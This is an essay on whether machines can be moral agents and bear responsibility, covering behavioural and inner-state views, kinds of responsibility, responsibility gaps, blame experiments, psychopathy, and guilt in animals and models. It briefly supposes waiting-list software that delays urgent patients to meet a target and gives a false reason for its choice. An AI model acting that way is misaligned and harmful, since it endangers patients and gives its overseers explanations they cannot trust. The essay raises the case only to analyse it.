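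The difficulty of checking for inner states may still affect how we should behave. Many shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. This is sensible, because staff can't see how old people are, but it doesn't change the legal age for buying alcohol. Johansson's proposal to treat anything with the usual outward signs as a moral agent is a policy of this kind. Behdadi and Munthe think the proposal weakens Floridi and Sanders's case for a new definition, since the old one need not get in the way of practical decisions.

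Behdadi and Munthe also give a moral reason for being generous about what counts as a moral agent. They think it is better to treat some things as moral agents when they are not than to exclude some that are. Véliz's worry about people escaping blame makes this less convincing, because it suggests that including too many can also do harm. A reason to be cautious about excluding something is also not evidence that it is a moral agent.

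### Taking the states one at a time

A theory of moral agency can require some of the three states and not others. Intention is the hardest to give up, because without it we may have no action to judge. Gudmunsen does not require consciousness but does require intentional states, which include beliefs and desires as well as intentions. He thinks an agent has these if its internal states play the right roles, and that many artificial agents already have them. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the states to mean something to the system itself and not only to its users. It also holds that moral responsibility requires commitments and the capacity to attribute actions to oneself. Someone could therefore agree with both that intentional states are necessary and still not know whether a particular chatbot has any.

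The need for conscience is easier to question. Gudmunsen imagines a person who can't speak and has no concepts for the reasons he acts on, but who helps others out of sympathy or by copying what they do. Gudmunsen thinks this person can respond to moral reasons. If that is right, an agent could do this without ever judging its own conduct. Semler would disagree, because she thinks moral agents need moral concepts.

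Guilt is easier to drop as a requirement for moral agency than intention or conscience, because the arguments for those two don't depend on it and the main argument for requiring guilt applies only to agents that can deserve blame.

The three positions treat the states as follows:

| State | Inner-state view | Behavioural view | Capacity view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Usually required | Not required, though Sullins asks for behaviour that we can explain only by intention | Required, but it need not feel like anything |
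| Conscience | Required if being under a duty depends on it | Not required, because other people can set the standard | Not required as a feeling, but the agent must be able to act on moral reasons |
| Guilt | Required if moral agents must be able to deserve blame | Not required | Not required |

### Asking who should take part instead

Behdadi and Munthe think philosophers should stop looking for the necessary and sufficient conditions of moral agency. They would instead ask how far to include machines in practices that we normally reserve for moral agents, such as sharing responsibility for a decision. For example, a hospital could ask whether to let a machine change a patient's dose without a doctor's approval, and who should answer to the family if it makes a mistake. The hospital would consider how useful the machine is, what harm it could do and how working with it might change the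 staff. Behdadi and Munthe say people could discuss all of this without the term "moral agent".

They suggest that we might treat very advanced machines as we treat children, giving them more responsibility as they develop. They also recognise a difficulty they call the demarcation problem. Any rule that keeps machines out of a practice may also keep out some people who belong in it, and any rule that lets in everyone who belongs may let in machines that don't. If a hospital allowed only staff who felt remorse to make decisions, it might have to exclude a competent doctor who felt none.

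*Artificial Persons* considers a similar way to avoid the dispute. It uses the philosopher John Rawls's political conception of a person, which requires two moral powers: a sense of justice and a conception of the good. People can adopt this conception without agreeing about what mental states are. But the paper says it would be "too cute by half" to conclude from this alone that the two powers don't require feeling.

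Semler objects that we can't decide whom to include without considering what they are capable of. Someone who began to form a relationship with a person on the telephone would change her mind if she discovered that the voice was an automated recording, because the recording lacks capacities she had assumed it had. Semler also thinks that disagreement about the conditions of moral agency is a reason to keep working on them.

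Behdadi and Munthe could accept much of this. They say that we may still consider consciousness, rationality and the other disputed features when deciding whom to include, but that ethical reasons should determine which of them matter. The answer can therefore vary between practices. A machine might need very little to adjust a drip and much more to comfort a dying patient. As Semler accepts, knowing that something is a moral agent would not settle where to include it.

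But some practices depend on the facts that Behdadi and Munthe hope to avoid arguing about. As Bernáth argues, a machine is not responsible just because blaming it is useful. A family deciding whether to accept an apology from the machine that gave their father the wrong dose would want to know whether it was capable of being sorry.

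## Moral agents who are responsible and moral agents who are not

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, by Floridi and Sanders, separates the question of who or what is the moral source of an action from the question of whether that source deserves praise or blame. A non-responsible moral agent does good or wrong but, unlike a responsible one, can't deserve praise or blame for it. For example, a machine that gives a patient the wrong dose may be the moral source of that action, but Floridi and Sanders accept that there may be no point in blaming it if it can't be sorry.

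Critics reply that there is no point in calling a machine a moral agent if nobody could sensibly put it on trial. Floridi (2014), in *Artificial agents and their moral nature*, calls this reply a "juridical fallacy" because it assumes that all moral judgement is about responsibility. He gives three examples of moral judgements that he thinks are not about responsibility.

### Children, rescue dogs and Oedipus

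Parents judge their children's actions before the children are old enough to be responsible. A mother might tell her three-year-old that it was unkind to push his sister off the swing. Floridi takes this to show that she regards him as the source of a moral action.

She may only be teaching him what unkindness is. Parents also thank babies for handing over a spoon, long before the babies have any idea of giving. But some children know that pushing hurts and still can't control their tempers well enough to deserve much blame. When they push someone, it is natural to say that they did something wrong. The example works for these children because they partly understand what they did.

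Floridi expects critics to say that children are a special case, since they will become responsible later. His second example is therefore search-and-rescue dogs, which will never become responsible. These dogs often save lives, but he says the search is a game to them and they are not morally responsible. He still counts them as moral agents because they may cause good or evil.

Suppose a dog has learned that it gets a ball for finding a person under the snow. It would search just as eagerly for a refugee hiding from soldiers if the soldiers had the ball. The dog can't tell the difference between a rescue and a search that helps to commit a crime. The example shows that a dog can be the source of a great good, but it shows that the dog did right only if being the source of good is enough for doing right, which is what Floridi needs to prove.

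The third example is Oedipus, who tried hard to avoid killing his father and marrying his mother, but did both and only later learned who they were. Floridi calls him "a moral agent without responsibility".

Oedipus has intentions, a conscience and a capacity for guilt, which he shows by blinding himself. He would deserve blame if he had known who his parents were. Philosophers would say that he has an excuse, meaning that something about this particular act, here his ignorance, removes the blame. He is still a responsible moral agent, even though he is not responsible for this act. A dog has an exemption, because it is not the kind of being that can deserve blame for anything.

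Floridi makes a similar distinction between cases where blaming an agent is unfair, for example because it lacked information, and cases where blaming it makes no sense. He says that only the second problem matters for machines. Oedipus lacked information, so on Floridi's own account he is the wrong kind of example.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel differently about the death than a bystander would, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Causing harm can therefore matter even without blame. But it matters to the driver because, unlike an email filter, he can think about what he did.

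### Acting for moral reasons without being responsible

In *Can Animals Be Moral?*, Mark Rowlands (2012) describes a more convincing kind of moral agent that isn't responsible for its actions. He calls a being a *moral subject* if moral considerations sometimes motivate it, and reserves the term "moral agent" for beings that are responsible for what they do. One of his examples is Grace, an elephant who lifted a dying matriarch back onto her feet, tried to push her into walking, and stayed beside her after she fell again.

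Rowlands thinks that an animal like Grace may act out of concern, and that this concern is a moral motive because it responds to another animal's distress. Grace doesn't need to think that she *ought* to help. Rowlands doesn't claim that she deserves moral praise, since praise and blame would require an understanding of her own motives that she lacks.

If he is right about her motive, Grace differs from the dog searching for its ball. She acts because of the good she is trying to do, and she would have no such reason to help a hunter find the matriarch. Even someone who doubts that elephants feel this kind of concern can agree that a being that did feel it would be doing something good. Semler would not call Grace a moral agent, however, because Grace has no moral concepts.

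Michael and Susan Anderson allow for a machine that can justify what it does but may have no motives. This is almost the opposite of Rowlands's animals, which have moral motives but can't justify what they do. The Andersons think a machine can do right without intention or free will, but in a 2007 article that Behdadi and Munthe quote, they accept that responsibility requires both in some sense. For example, a machine that reminds patients to take their tablets might stop reminding a man who has refused them, and explain that the choice is his. On the Andersons' view, the machine has done right but deserves no credit.

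The Andersons' distinction is useful only if the principle the machine cites is part of why it stopped, because a parrot that had learned to say "the choice is his" at the right moment would not have justified anything.

### Three kinds of responsibility

Responsibility is itself more than one thing. Gary Watson (1996), in *Two Faces of Responsibility*, divided it into two kinds, and David Shoemaker later argued for three. Suppose that Martin reads out a colleague's private message at an office party and everyone laughs at her. We can ask about:

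- **attributability**, which is whether the act shows what Martin is like, for example that he is cruel;
- **answerability**, which is whether we can ask Martin for his reasons, including why he read the message out instead of keeping quiet;
- **accountability**, which is whether his colleague can properly resent what he did and demand an apology.

Gogoshin (2021) explains in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* that Shoemaker connects each kind of responsibility with a different feature of the agent. Attributability depends on character, answerability on judgements about what is worth doing, and accountability on regard for other people. An agent might have only one of these features and so be responsible in only one way. The table applies this to four cases.

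| Agent | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A five-year-old who breaks a friend's toy in a temper | Partial, because her character is still forming | Partial: she can say that he wouldn't share, but not why that was a good enough reason | Slight, and mostly a way of teaching her |
| A dog that bites a visitor | Possible, if it is bad-tempered | None | None |
| A company that hides a fault in its heaters | Yes, if hiding faults is its policy | Yes, through its records and managers | Open to fines, but philosophers dispute whether it can deserve blame |
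| A software agent that delays urgent patients to meet a target | Possible, if it regularly puts targets before patients | Doubtful, because its explanation may not be the real reason | None that it could feel, though engineers can correct it |

The child shows that responsibility comes in degrees, so there may be no exact age at which she changes from a non-responsible moral agent into a responsible one. The dog is harder to classify. Its owner might say that biting was typical of the dog, which resembles attributing an act to a person's character. But Martin's cruelty is a moral fault because it concerns how he values other people, whereas a dog may bite because its hip hurts. Whether a dog's temper counts as character in the relevant sense depends on whether the dog can care about others, which returns us to Rowlands.

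### Whether holding a machine responsible makes it so

In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) draws on Watson and Shoemaker to argue that we could hold machines responsible in some ways but not others. A machine that lacks regard for people might still be responsible in the sense of attributability or answerability. Tigard points out that we already fine companies, although it is implausible that they respond to punishment as a person should. He admits that the responsibility he ascribes to machines falls short of what we ascribe to people. He also expects sanctions to work less well on a system more intelligent than we are.

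Part of his case is that responsibility depends partly on our practices, and that we can often adapt these practices to AI. Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility*, objects that holding someone responsible doesn't make them responsible. He imagines a tourist in China whom officials wrongly accuse of spying. They ask where a secret briefcase is, and he truthfully says he doesn't know. State television broadcasts the story and a billion people blame him, but he still doesn't know where the briefcase is and isn't to blame.

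This is a good argument against the idea that blame alone could make a machine responsible. But Champagne mostly assumes that machines lack whatever would make them responsible. He also predicts that people will always care whether an agent is "really" responsible. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about whether machines can be responsible.

His argument about answerability is more specific. He cites roboticists who found that the parts of a robot that produce the most trusted explanations need not be the parts that do the task well. The waiting-list software might give a patient's stable condition as the reason for moving her down, when it moved her because of the target. Gogoshin notes that people also make up reasons afterwards. But Martin can sometimes change what he does because someone has shown him that his reason was bad. A machine would have to be able to do this too before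 its explanations made it answerable, and engineers could test whether it can.

In *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) look for the condition of responsibility that would be hardest for machines to meet. Philosophers usually hold that responsibility requires control and awareness. On a popular account, an agent has control if it can notice reasons, including moral ones, and act on them. To meet the awareness condition, the agent must know what it is doing, whether the action is right or wrong, its likely consequences and at least one acceptable alternative. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller see no reason in principle why a machine could not meet the usual versions of both conditions.

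They think the difficulty is that an agent must be aware of *itself* as the one acting. If someone asks a man why he is ringing a bell and he replies that he didn't know he was ringing it, he wasn't ringing it intentionally. Knowing that somebody is ringing the bell is not enough. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag. The bag was in his own trolley. He had known that a shopper was making a mess, but he only stopped to fix the bag when he realised, "I am making a mess."

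Many philosophers assume that thoughts of this kind require consciousness. If that is right, no unconscious machine could be responsible. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave the question open because they think nobody yet has a satisfactory theory of such thoughts. Hakli and Mäkelä are more doubtful. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), they say that machines would not seem to be moral agents fit to be held responsible even if they had the right kind of control and knowledge.

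### Robots that reliably follow moral rules

Gogoshin goes further than Tigard and argues that some robots could be fully responsible agents. The argument starts from Strawson's idea that we can learn what responsibility is from how we hold one another responsible:

1. A responsible agent is one with the ability that our practices of praise and blame reflect and encourage.
2. These practices reflect and encourage the ability to behave reliably as morality requires, whatever the agent's reasons.
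3. Therefore, anything with this ability is a responsible agent.
4. A robot could have this ability.
5. Therefore, a robot could be a responsible agent.

The second premise is the controversial one. Gogoshin supports it by pointing out that we can't see other people's motives. We rarely ask someone why he did the right thing, so we approve of a man who helps a neighbour only to impress his friends. Blame also works mainly by being unpleasant. If a man breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to finish watching a match, his friend's resentment gives him a reason to keep his promises in future. But the reason is that resentment is unpleasant, which isn't what made breaking the promise wrong. In Gogoshin's view, we are programming one another to behave well. Some people go on to act for moral reasons, which Gogoshin calls moral autonomy, but responsibility doesn't require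 it.

The example of the match also counts against the premise. The friend is resentful because he found out about the match. If the man had stayed away because his daughter was ill, his behaviour would have been the same, but the friend would probably not have resented him. We often misjudge motives, but we are still trying to respond to them.

Gogoshin also accepts that adults who consistently break moral rules lack the ability that responsibility requires. A salesman who has cheated every customer for thirty years would then not be responsible, while one who cheated a single customer would be. This seems backwards unless the first salesman is unable to stop, and he may be able to deal honestly but prefer the money.

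Gogoshin concedes that robots can't feel guilt and that it might never be appropriate to blame them, but argues that deserving blame is different from being someone others should actively blame. This distinction holds for people. A woman who has apologised and paid for the damage she caused was still at fault, though her neighbour should now drop the subject. But blaming her was appropriate at one time. If it is never appropriate to blame a robot, calling it responsible seems to mean little more than that we can rely on it.

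One of Gogoshin's proposals doesn't depend on the argument. Some people can't answer properly for what they do, perhaps because of addiction or mental illness, but their victims still need help. Gogoshin suggests institutions that would support both wrongdoers and their victims, and make amends where the wrongdoers can't. The same institutions could deal with harm that robots cause.

### Whether the dispute is only about words

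Himma treats accountability as part of what "moral agent" means, so for him a non-responsible moral agent is a contradiction in terms. Floridi and Sanders use the term more broadly, so the two sides may only be disagreeing about what it means.

David Chalmers (2011), in *Verbal Disputes*, suggests testing whether a dispute is verbal by setting aside the disputed term and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Very little remains in the case of the rescue dog, since Himma and Floridi can agree that the dog found the man, that this was good, and that the dog deserves no moral credit. The same is true of the email filter.

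More of the disagreement remains in the case of Grace. Without the words "moral agent", people can still disagree about whether an elephant's concern for another elephant is a moral reason, or whether only someone who can reflect on her reasons can have moral reasons. They can also disagree about whether the Andersons' machine stops its reminders *because* the choice is the patient's. These disagreements concern elephants and machines, and what acting for a moral reason involves.

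Behdadi and Munthe raise a different problem for anyone who separates moral agency from responsibility. We normally think that if a moral agent is the source of a wrong action, the agent has done wrong. As Behdadi and Munthe read the Andersons, a machine could perform an evil action without the evil being attributable to it. That makes it unclear in what sense the machine, and not just the event, was bad.

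Floridi and Sanders avoid this by allowing us to attribute the evil to the machine without blaming it. Behdadi and Munthe see this as an advantage because it lets us say that something worse than a technical fault has occurred. But if we attribute the delay to the waiting-list software only because the software caused it, we could attribute a flood to a river in the same way. Watson's attributability requires the act to express something about the agent, such as what it values. A behavioural view that added this requirement would have an answer to Behdadi and Munthe, but it would no longer count the filter, and probably the rescue dog, as moral agents.

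### When no person is to blame

Robert Williams was killed in 1979 at a Ford factory in Michigan. Champagne describes him as possibly the first person to die as a result of a robot. In 1983 a jury awarded his family $10 million from the company that had made the system, without needing to decide whether the robot was a moral agent.

Responsibility may be harder to assign when a machine learns. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers and operators of learning machines can't predict what the machines will do, and so can't be responsible for it. If the machine isn't responsible either, nobody is. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Behdadi and Munthe say that Floridi and Sanders's view creates one, because it allows a machine to do wrong with nobody to blame.

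If no person was at fault and the machine can't be, nobody is to blame, whether we call the machine a moral agent or a complicated tool. Calling it a moral agent may still help people escape blame, as Véliz fears. Floridi and Sanders say that we can stop looking for a person at fault once we find that the source of an evil is not human. But an investigator who stopped at the waiting-list software would never ask who had set the target.

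Matthias also infers too quickly that people are not responsible for harms they could not predict. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller note that people can be responsible for a harm they did not foresee in detail, provided they knew they were creating a significant risk of harm. Someone who keeps a tiger in his garden can't predict whom it will attack, but he can still be responsible for the attack. A hospital that gives untested software control of its waiting list is in a similar position. Porter, in a doctoral thesis on autonomous systems, traces responsibility for unforeseen harms to the people who chose to delegate a task to the system.

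Sometimes a machine does serious harm even though everyone took proper care. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens propose that someone should agree in advance to take the blame for any such harm. This would give victims someone to hold to account, but agreeing to accept blame doesn't make a person deserve it. Agreeing to pay compensation is different, because people often owe compensation for accidents that were not their fault, as an insurer does when a storm damages a roof.

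Compensation may not satisfy everyone. John Danaher has argued that people also want someone to punish, and that machines will create a "retribution gap" when nobody deserves punishment. People may then punish someone who happened to be nearby, such as the nurse on duty when the software failed.

### Whom people blame in experiments

Experiments can show whether people separate doing wrong from deserving blame. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) recruited 614 people in the United States online and kept the answers of the 513 who passed their checks. Each participant read a short story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater.

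The story had 12 versions. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season made many people ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was hurt. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

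What Jarvis knew had the largest effect, accounting for about 19% of the variation in ratings of wrongness and 22% of the variation in blame, once the effects of the other factors were removed. The kind of agent made no significant difference to wrongness (0.1%) and a small difference to blame (3.8%). Participants blamed the company about as much as the human. They blamed the robot somewhat less than the human in three of the four situations, but not when Jarvis knew nothing and nobody was hurt.

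The robot also received *less* blame when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. They suspect that when a robot does real damage, people start looking for a human to blame. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.078).

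Bigman and colleagues, whom HealthExec quotes, predict by contrast that the more damage robots do, the more people will see them as having intentions and being responsible. The two claims may be compatible, because Bigman and colleagues are describing what happens when people can't find another person to blame, whereas in the story about Jarvis people could blame the farming company. An experiment that removed the company from the story could test this. Bertram Malle and colleagues had earlier found that people blame robots more than humans for certain harmful decisions, but Stuart and Kneer's results did not confirm this.

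These answers are about one story with an imaginary robot, and come from people who had not yet used today's AI systems. As Stuart and Kneer accept, the answers also can't show that a robot *deserves* blame. They do suggest that ordinary people distinguish between the two questions as Floridi and Sanders do, since participants thought the robot's action was as wrong as the human's but blamed the robot less. However, participants judged wrongness mainly by what Jarvis knew, not by the harm done. They were about as willing to say that the robot knew as that the human did, even when they could say more cautiously that it "had information".

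## What conscience and guilt do, and whether anything else can do it

A woman reversing out of a tight parking space scrapes the car next to hers. Nobody sees it happen, but she realises that driving away would be unfair to the owner, so she leaves a note with her phone number. When the owner rings, she is so obviously upset that he believes her promise to pay.

Conscience and guilt did four things here: they helped the woman notice that driving away would be wrong, kept her from doing it, prompted her to repair the damage, and showed the owner that he could trust her. If something without feelings could do all four, it would have a good substitute for conscience and guilt, at least for people who value them for their effects.

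### Noticing wrongs

Psychopaths are an obvious group to study, because psychologists describe them as people who feel little guilt. Clinicians usually assess psychopathy with the Hare Psychopathy Checklist, which has 20 items worth up to two points each. Common cutoffs for psychopathy are 25 and 30 out of 40.

If noticing wrongs depends on feeling, psychopaths should be bad at it. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventions, as most schoolchildren can. He asked whether acts such as hitting someone or talking in class would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed them. According to *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* (Larsen, 2020), Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten non-psychopaths and found that the psychopaths had trouble telling the two kinds of rule apart.

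Blair's psychopaths tended to say that every transgression was wrong, even if the authorities allowed it. This mistake is surprising, because someone who doesn't understand morality might be expected to treat hitting as a mere breach of the rules, like talking in class. Blair thought they answered this way because they were in custody and wanted to look reformed. Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that the same answers could mean psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

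For *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a list of wrongful acts and told them that exactly half would be wrong even if there were no rule against them. They did this to discourage prisoners from condemning everything to look good. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, and the researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

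Levy thinks this version instead tested whether prisoners could predict which acts most people would call wrong, which an anthropologist can do for a culture whose morality she rejects. It also helped them by revealing how many acts belonged in each group. Intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the results, as one would expect if prisoners were working out how other people use moral words. The total psychopathy score made no difference, but prisoners who scored higher on the checklist's emotional items did worse.

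Other tests have found only small differences. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that would otherwise kill five people. Others asked people which reasons mattered most in a moral decision. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was 0.16 for the dilemmas and 0.10 for the reasons, so psychopathy accounted for roughly 3% and 1% of the variation. Even the larger figure does not clearly show a moral failing, because the "unusual" answer to the dilemmas was to sacrifice one person to save several, which many consequentialists would defend.

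These tests may also miss the wrongs that psychopaths find hardest to notice. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separated two kinds of harm that earlier research had mixed together, and found that psychopathic traits clearly affected how people judged frightening someone but had very little effect on how they judged injuring someone. This may be because people can learn a rule against hitting from their parents, but rely partly on their own reactions to recognise that a joke has become a threat.

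Knowing what society condemns also differs from condemning it oneself. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study that asked some Americans whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ somewhat from other people, both in what they find acceptable and in what they think society would accept.

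People who feel little guilt can apparently recognise most wrongs, but it doesn't follow that someone who felt nothing could. Larsen argues that psychopaths have the usual emotions in a weaker form. They might feel enough disapproval to recognise that bullying is wrong, though not how wrong it is. Nobody had tested this directly when he wrote. He also notes that people who cannot process emotions tend to lose all motivation, which psychopaths do not.

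The evidence on psychopaths gives Semler some support, because it suggests that people can tell moral rules from conventions without strong feelings. But Levy's objection also applies to machines. A chatbot trained on millions of arguments about right and wrong could sort the prisoners' list correctly by predicting what people would say.

### Holding the agent back

Knowing that something is wrong does not always stop people from doing it. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* (Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues, 2013) reports that students with more psychopathic traits gave much the same answers as others about whether an action was acceptable, but different answers about whether they would do it. Maaike Cima and colleagues, whose experiment Marshall and colleagues describe, concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care enough to act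 on it.

If they are right, a psychopath who cheats a widow out of her savings knows he is doing wrong, which makes him a good example of a moral agent who feels little guilt. But he may still be capable of guilt, so a defender of the inner-state view can say that a weak capacity is enough. His conscience is harder to classify, because he can judge his own conduct but that judgment has little effect on him.

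Levy thinks that some psychopaths do wrong but deserve much less blame for it than other offenders, even if they know the rules. Psychopaths have difficulty with mental time travel, the ability to remember one's past and imagine one's future in detail. Levy argues that without this ability they cannot properly understand what a person is, and so cannot intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer. On his view, a psychopath who kills a woman may intend her death without grasping that he is taking away the future she had planned, and he expresses something closer to what other people express when they harm an animal.

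It is also unclear whether psychopaths behave badly because they lack guilt. Maibom (2005) argues in *Moral unreason* that their practical reasoning is impaired too. A man who cannot keep a plan in mind may break a promise even if he would feel guilty about it. Kennett (2006) agrees in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?* that the evidence is compatible with the view that moral judgement depends on reason.

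Jeanette Kennett had already given a different argument for this view in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*, which compares psychopaths with autistic people. Researchers have said that both groups lack empathy, but autistic people do not generally share the psychopath's indifference to morality. If empathy made people moral, the two groups should be alike in their attitude to morality. The philosopher Julia Driver quotes Kennett as saying that autistic people "do seem capable of deep moral concerns". They may find it hard to tell what other people's interests are, but they recognise that those interests give them reasons to act. Kennett takes this as support for Kant's view that reason moves moral agents, and against Hume's view that feeling does.

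Elisa Aaltola, who defends a view closer to Hume's, replies that there are two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is working out what someone else feels, and affective empathy is feeling something in response. An autistic man might not realise that his sister is upset until she tells him, and then be very upset for her. A psychopath might see at once that she is upset and not care. Aaltola therefore thinks that autistic people have the kind of empathy that matters most. *Empatian lajeista ja niiden moraalisesta*, a Finnish review of her 2018 book *Varieties of Empathy*, explains that she puts affective empathy at the core of moral agency. She places reason and the other kinds of empathy in a ring around it, and the ability to reflect on all of them in the outermost ring.

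Even if Aaltola is right about empathy, other feelings might do what empathy does. Driver mentions Victoria McGeer's suggestion that autistic people's moral concern rests on a strong desire for order. A man who hates to see rules broken might return a lost purse without first imagining how its owner feels. If McGeer is right, that would weaken Kennett's argument, because a desire for order may involve feeling too. *Feeling for others* argues that people can be motivated not to harm others without empathy or sympathy, but this also doesn't show that they could be motivated without any feeling.

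Kennett and Aaltola assume that psychopaths lack some kind of empathy, but newer evidence gives reason to doubt it. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* summarises a 2025 review by Larsen and three colleagues of 66 studies with 5,711 participants. Of the 1,672 results, only 182 (11%) showed a statistically significant link between psychopathy scores and empathy. Chance alone would produce about 5%. Many of the studies used questionnaires of doubtful quality and reported their results incompletely, so psychopaths might still lack something that the tests did not measure. But philosophers can no longer assume that psychopaths lack empathy, or treat them as a natural experiment in what happens without it.

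The value of being held back by conscience also depends on what one is held back from. Huckleberry Finn, for example, feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery. On their raft, Jim says that he will buy his wife and children out of slavery, or have someone steal them if their owner refuses. Huck is shocked. He feels guilty because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, who has never harmed him. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, and meets two armed men looking for runaways, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck can't bring himself to tell them the truth, and says that the man is white. Afterwards he feels bad about having done wrong, but reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up.

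Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) describes Huck's dilemma over whether to turn Jim in as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck's conscience was working, but it was trying to stop him from doing the right thing. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he was responding to the fact that Jim is a person, even though he could not have put it that way. Both readings count against relying on conscience alone, but not against relying on feelings, since Huck's affection for Jim corrected his conscience. A machine that applied its makers' standards without any such affection would need another way to discover that those standards were wrong.

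### Prompting repair

Guilt affects how people act as well as how they feel. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) lists apology, accepting punishment, self-punishment and costly amends among the effects of guilt. *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2023) distinguishes guilt from shame with the philosopher Richard Joyce's example that someone feels guilt for having told a lie but shame for being a liar. Guilt makes people want to put things right, while shame makes them want to hide, so the woman in the car park might have driven off out of shame.

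Repair can also come from something other than a feeling. Björnsson and Hess describe a company, Acme, that apologises and cleans up a river because its policies require it. Whether such repair is a form of guilt depends on why it happens, and experiments on animals show that it can be hard to tell why one creature helps another.

In *Empathy and Pro-Social Behavior in Rats* (2011), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason housed rats in pairs for two weeks. They then shut one rat of each pair in a narrow tube with a door that the other rat, left free, could push open. Over 12 days of sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to free their companions, while only 5 of 40 learned to open a tube that was empty or held a toy rat. When a second tube held chocolate chips, the free rats opened both and usually left some chocolate for their companions.

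The researchers concluded that the rats were acting from empathy, but the rats might just have wanted company. Bartal and colleagues tried to rule this out by having the trapped rat's door open into a separate compartment, and the free rats still opened it. Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2014) replied that these rats had already learned to open the door when it brought them company. In their own experiment, rats that started with the separate compartment rarely opened the door. Bartal and colleagues (2016) then gave rats a drug that reduces anxiety. The drugged rats still opened a tube of chocolate but mostly stopped freeing their companions. This suggests that a feeling of distress played a part, although a rat could open the door to end its own distress without caring about the other rat's.

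Ants also rescue one another. Elise Nowbahari and colleagues (2009) tied ants down with nylon thread and partly buried them in sand. Their nestmates dug away the sand, pulled at their legs and bit the thread holding them. They did not bite the trapped ants or help ants from other colonies. They also ignored anaesthetised nestmates, probably because an unconscious ant cannot release the chemical signal that prompts rescue. Few people would explain this by empathy. The ants' behaviour is as precise as the rats', and in some ways more so, but a response to a chemical signal seems to be enough to produce it.

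Unlike the ants, mice tended companions that researchers had made unconscious, in two studies published in *Science* in 2025. Wenjian Sun and colleagues found that mice sniffed and groomed the unconscious mouse, then bit its mouth and pulled its tongue out, which opened its airway. Mice that received this attention recovered sooner. When the researchers put a small object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, its companion usually removed it. The mice did more for animals they knew. In the other study, Fangmiao Sun and colleagues traced similar grooming to activity in the medial amygdala, a part of the brain involved in social behaviour.

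An unconscious mouse cannot call for help, so the explanation for the ants' behaviour doesn't apply to the mice. But the mice may not have understood what they were doing. Pulling the tongue could be an instinctive response to a companion that doesn't move, one that natural selection might have favoured because it helped. To find out, researchers would need to change the situation so that the usual response no longer helped, and see whether the mice did something else. If the mice acted out of concern, they might be moral subjects in Rowlands's sense.

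None of these animals had caused the trouble it was dealing with, so the experiments are about helping, not guilt. They still give us reason to be careful about inferring guilt from repair. An agent that repairs damage it has done might be sorry, concerned for the victim, or following a signal as ants do, and the repair could look the same in each case.

### Showing others that the agent can be trusted

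The owner of the scraped car trusted the woman because she sounded upset. Such signs can mislead. In *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009), Alexandra Horowitz studied 14 pet dogs whose owners had forbidden them to eat a biscuit and then left the room. She sometimes gave the dog the biscuit and sometimes took it away, and she sometimes misinformed the owner about which she had done. The dogs' guilty look was a response to being scolded, and it appeared whether or not they had eaten the biscuit.

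Human guilt may have evolved partly because its signs are more reliable than this. Cimpeanu and colleagues use a mathematical model to study how that could happen. Pairs of players meet for several rounds, and each player can cooperate or defect in each round. A player who cooperates gives up *c* and gives the other player a larger benefit *b*, while a player who defects gives up nothing. So in any single round a player does better by defecting, but two players who keep cooperating do better than two who keep defecting.

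Some players feel guilt after defecting, which lowers their payoff by *g*. The players who matter most here start by defecting, feel guilty and cooperate from then on. Some of them have *non-social* guilt, which they feel whatever the other player is like. The others have *social* guilt, which they feel after both players have defected only if the other player feels guilty too. Finding out whether the other player does lowers their payoff by a further small amount, *s*.

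The table shows what each type earns over ten rounds if *b* is 2, *c* is 1, *g* is 2 and *s* is 0.1. For example, two players with social guilt earn nothing in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, then lose 2 for guilt and 0.1 for checking, which leaves 6.9.

| Player | Against social guilt | Against non-social guilt | Against a guiltless defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social guilt | 6.9 | 6.9 | −1 |
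| Non-social guilt | 7 | 7 | −11 |
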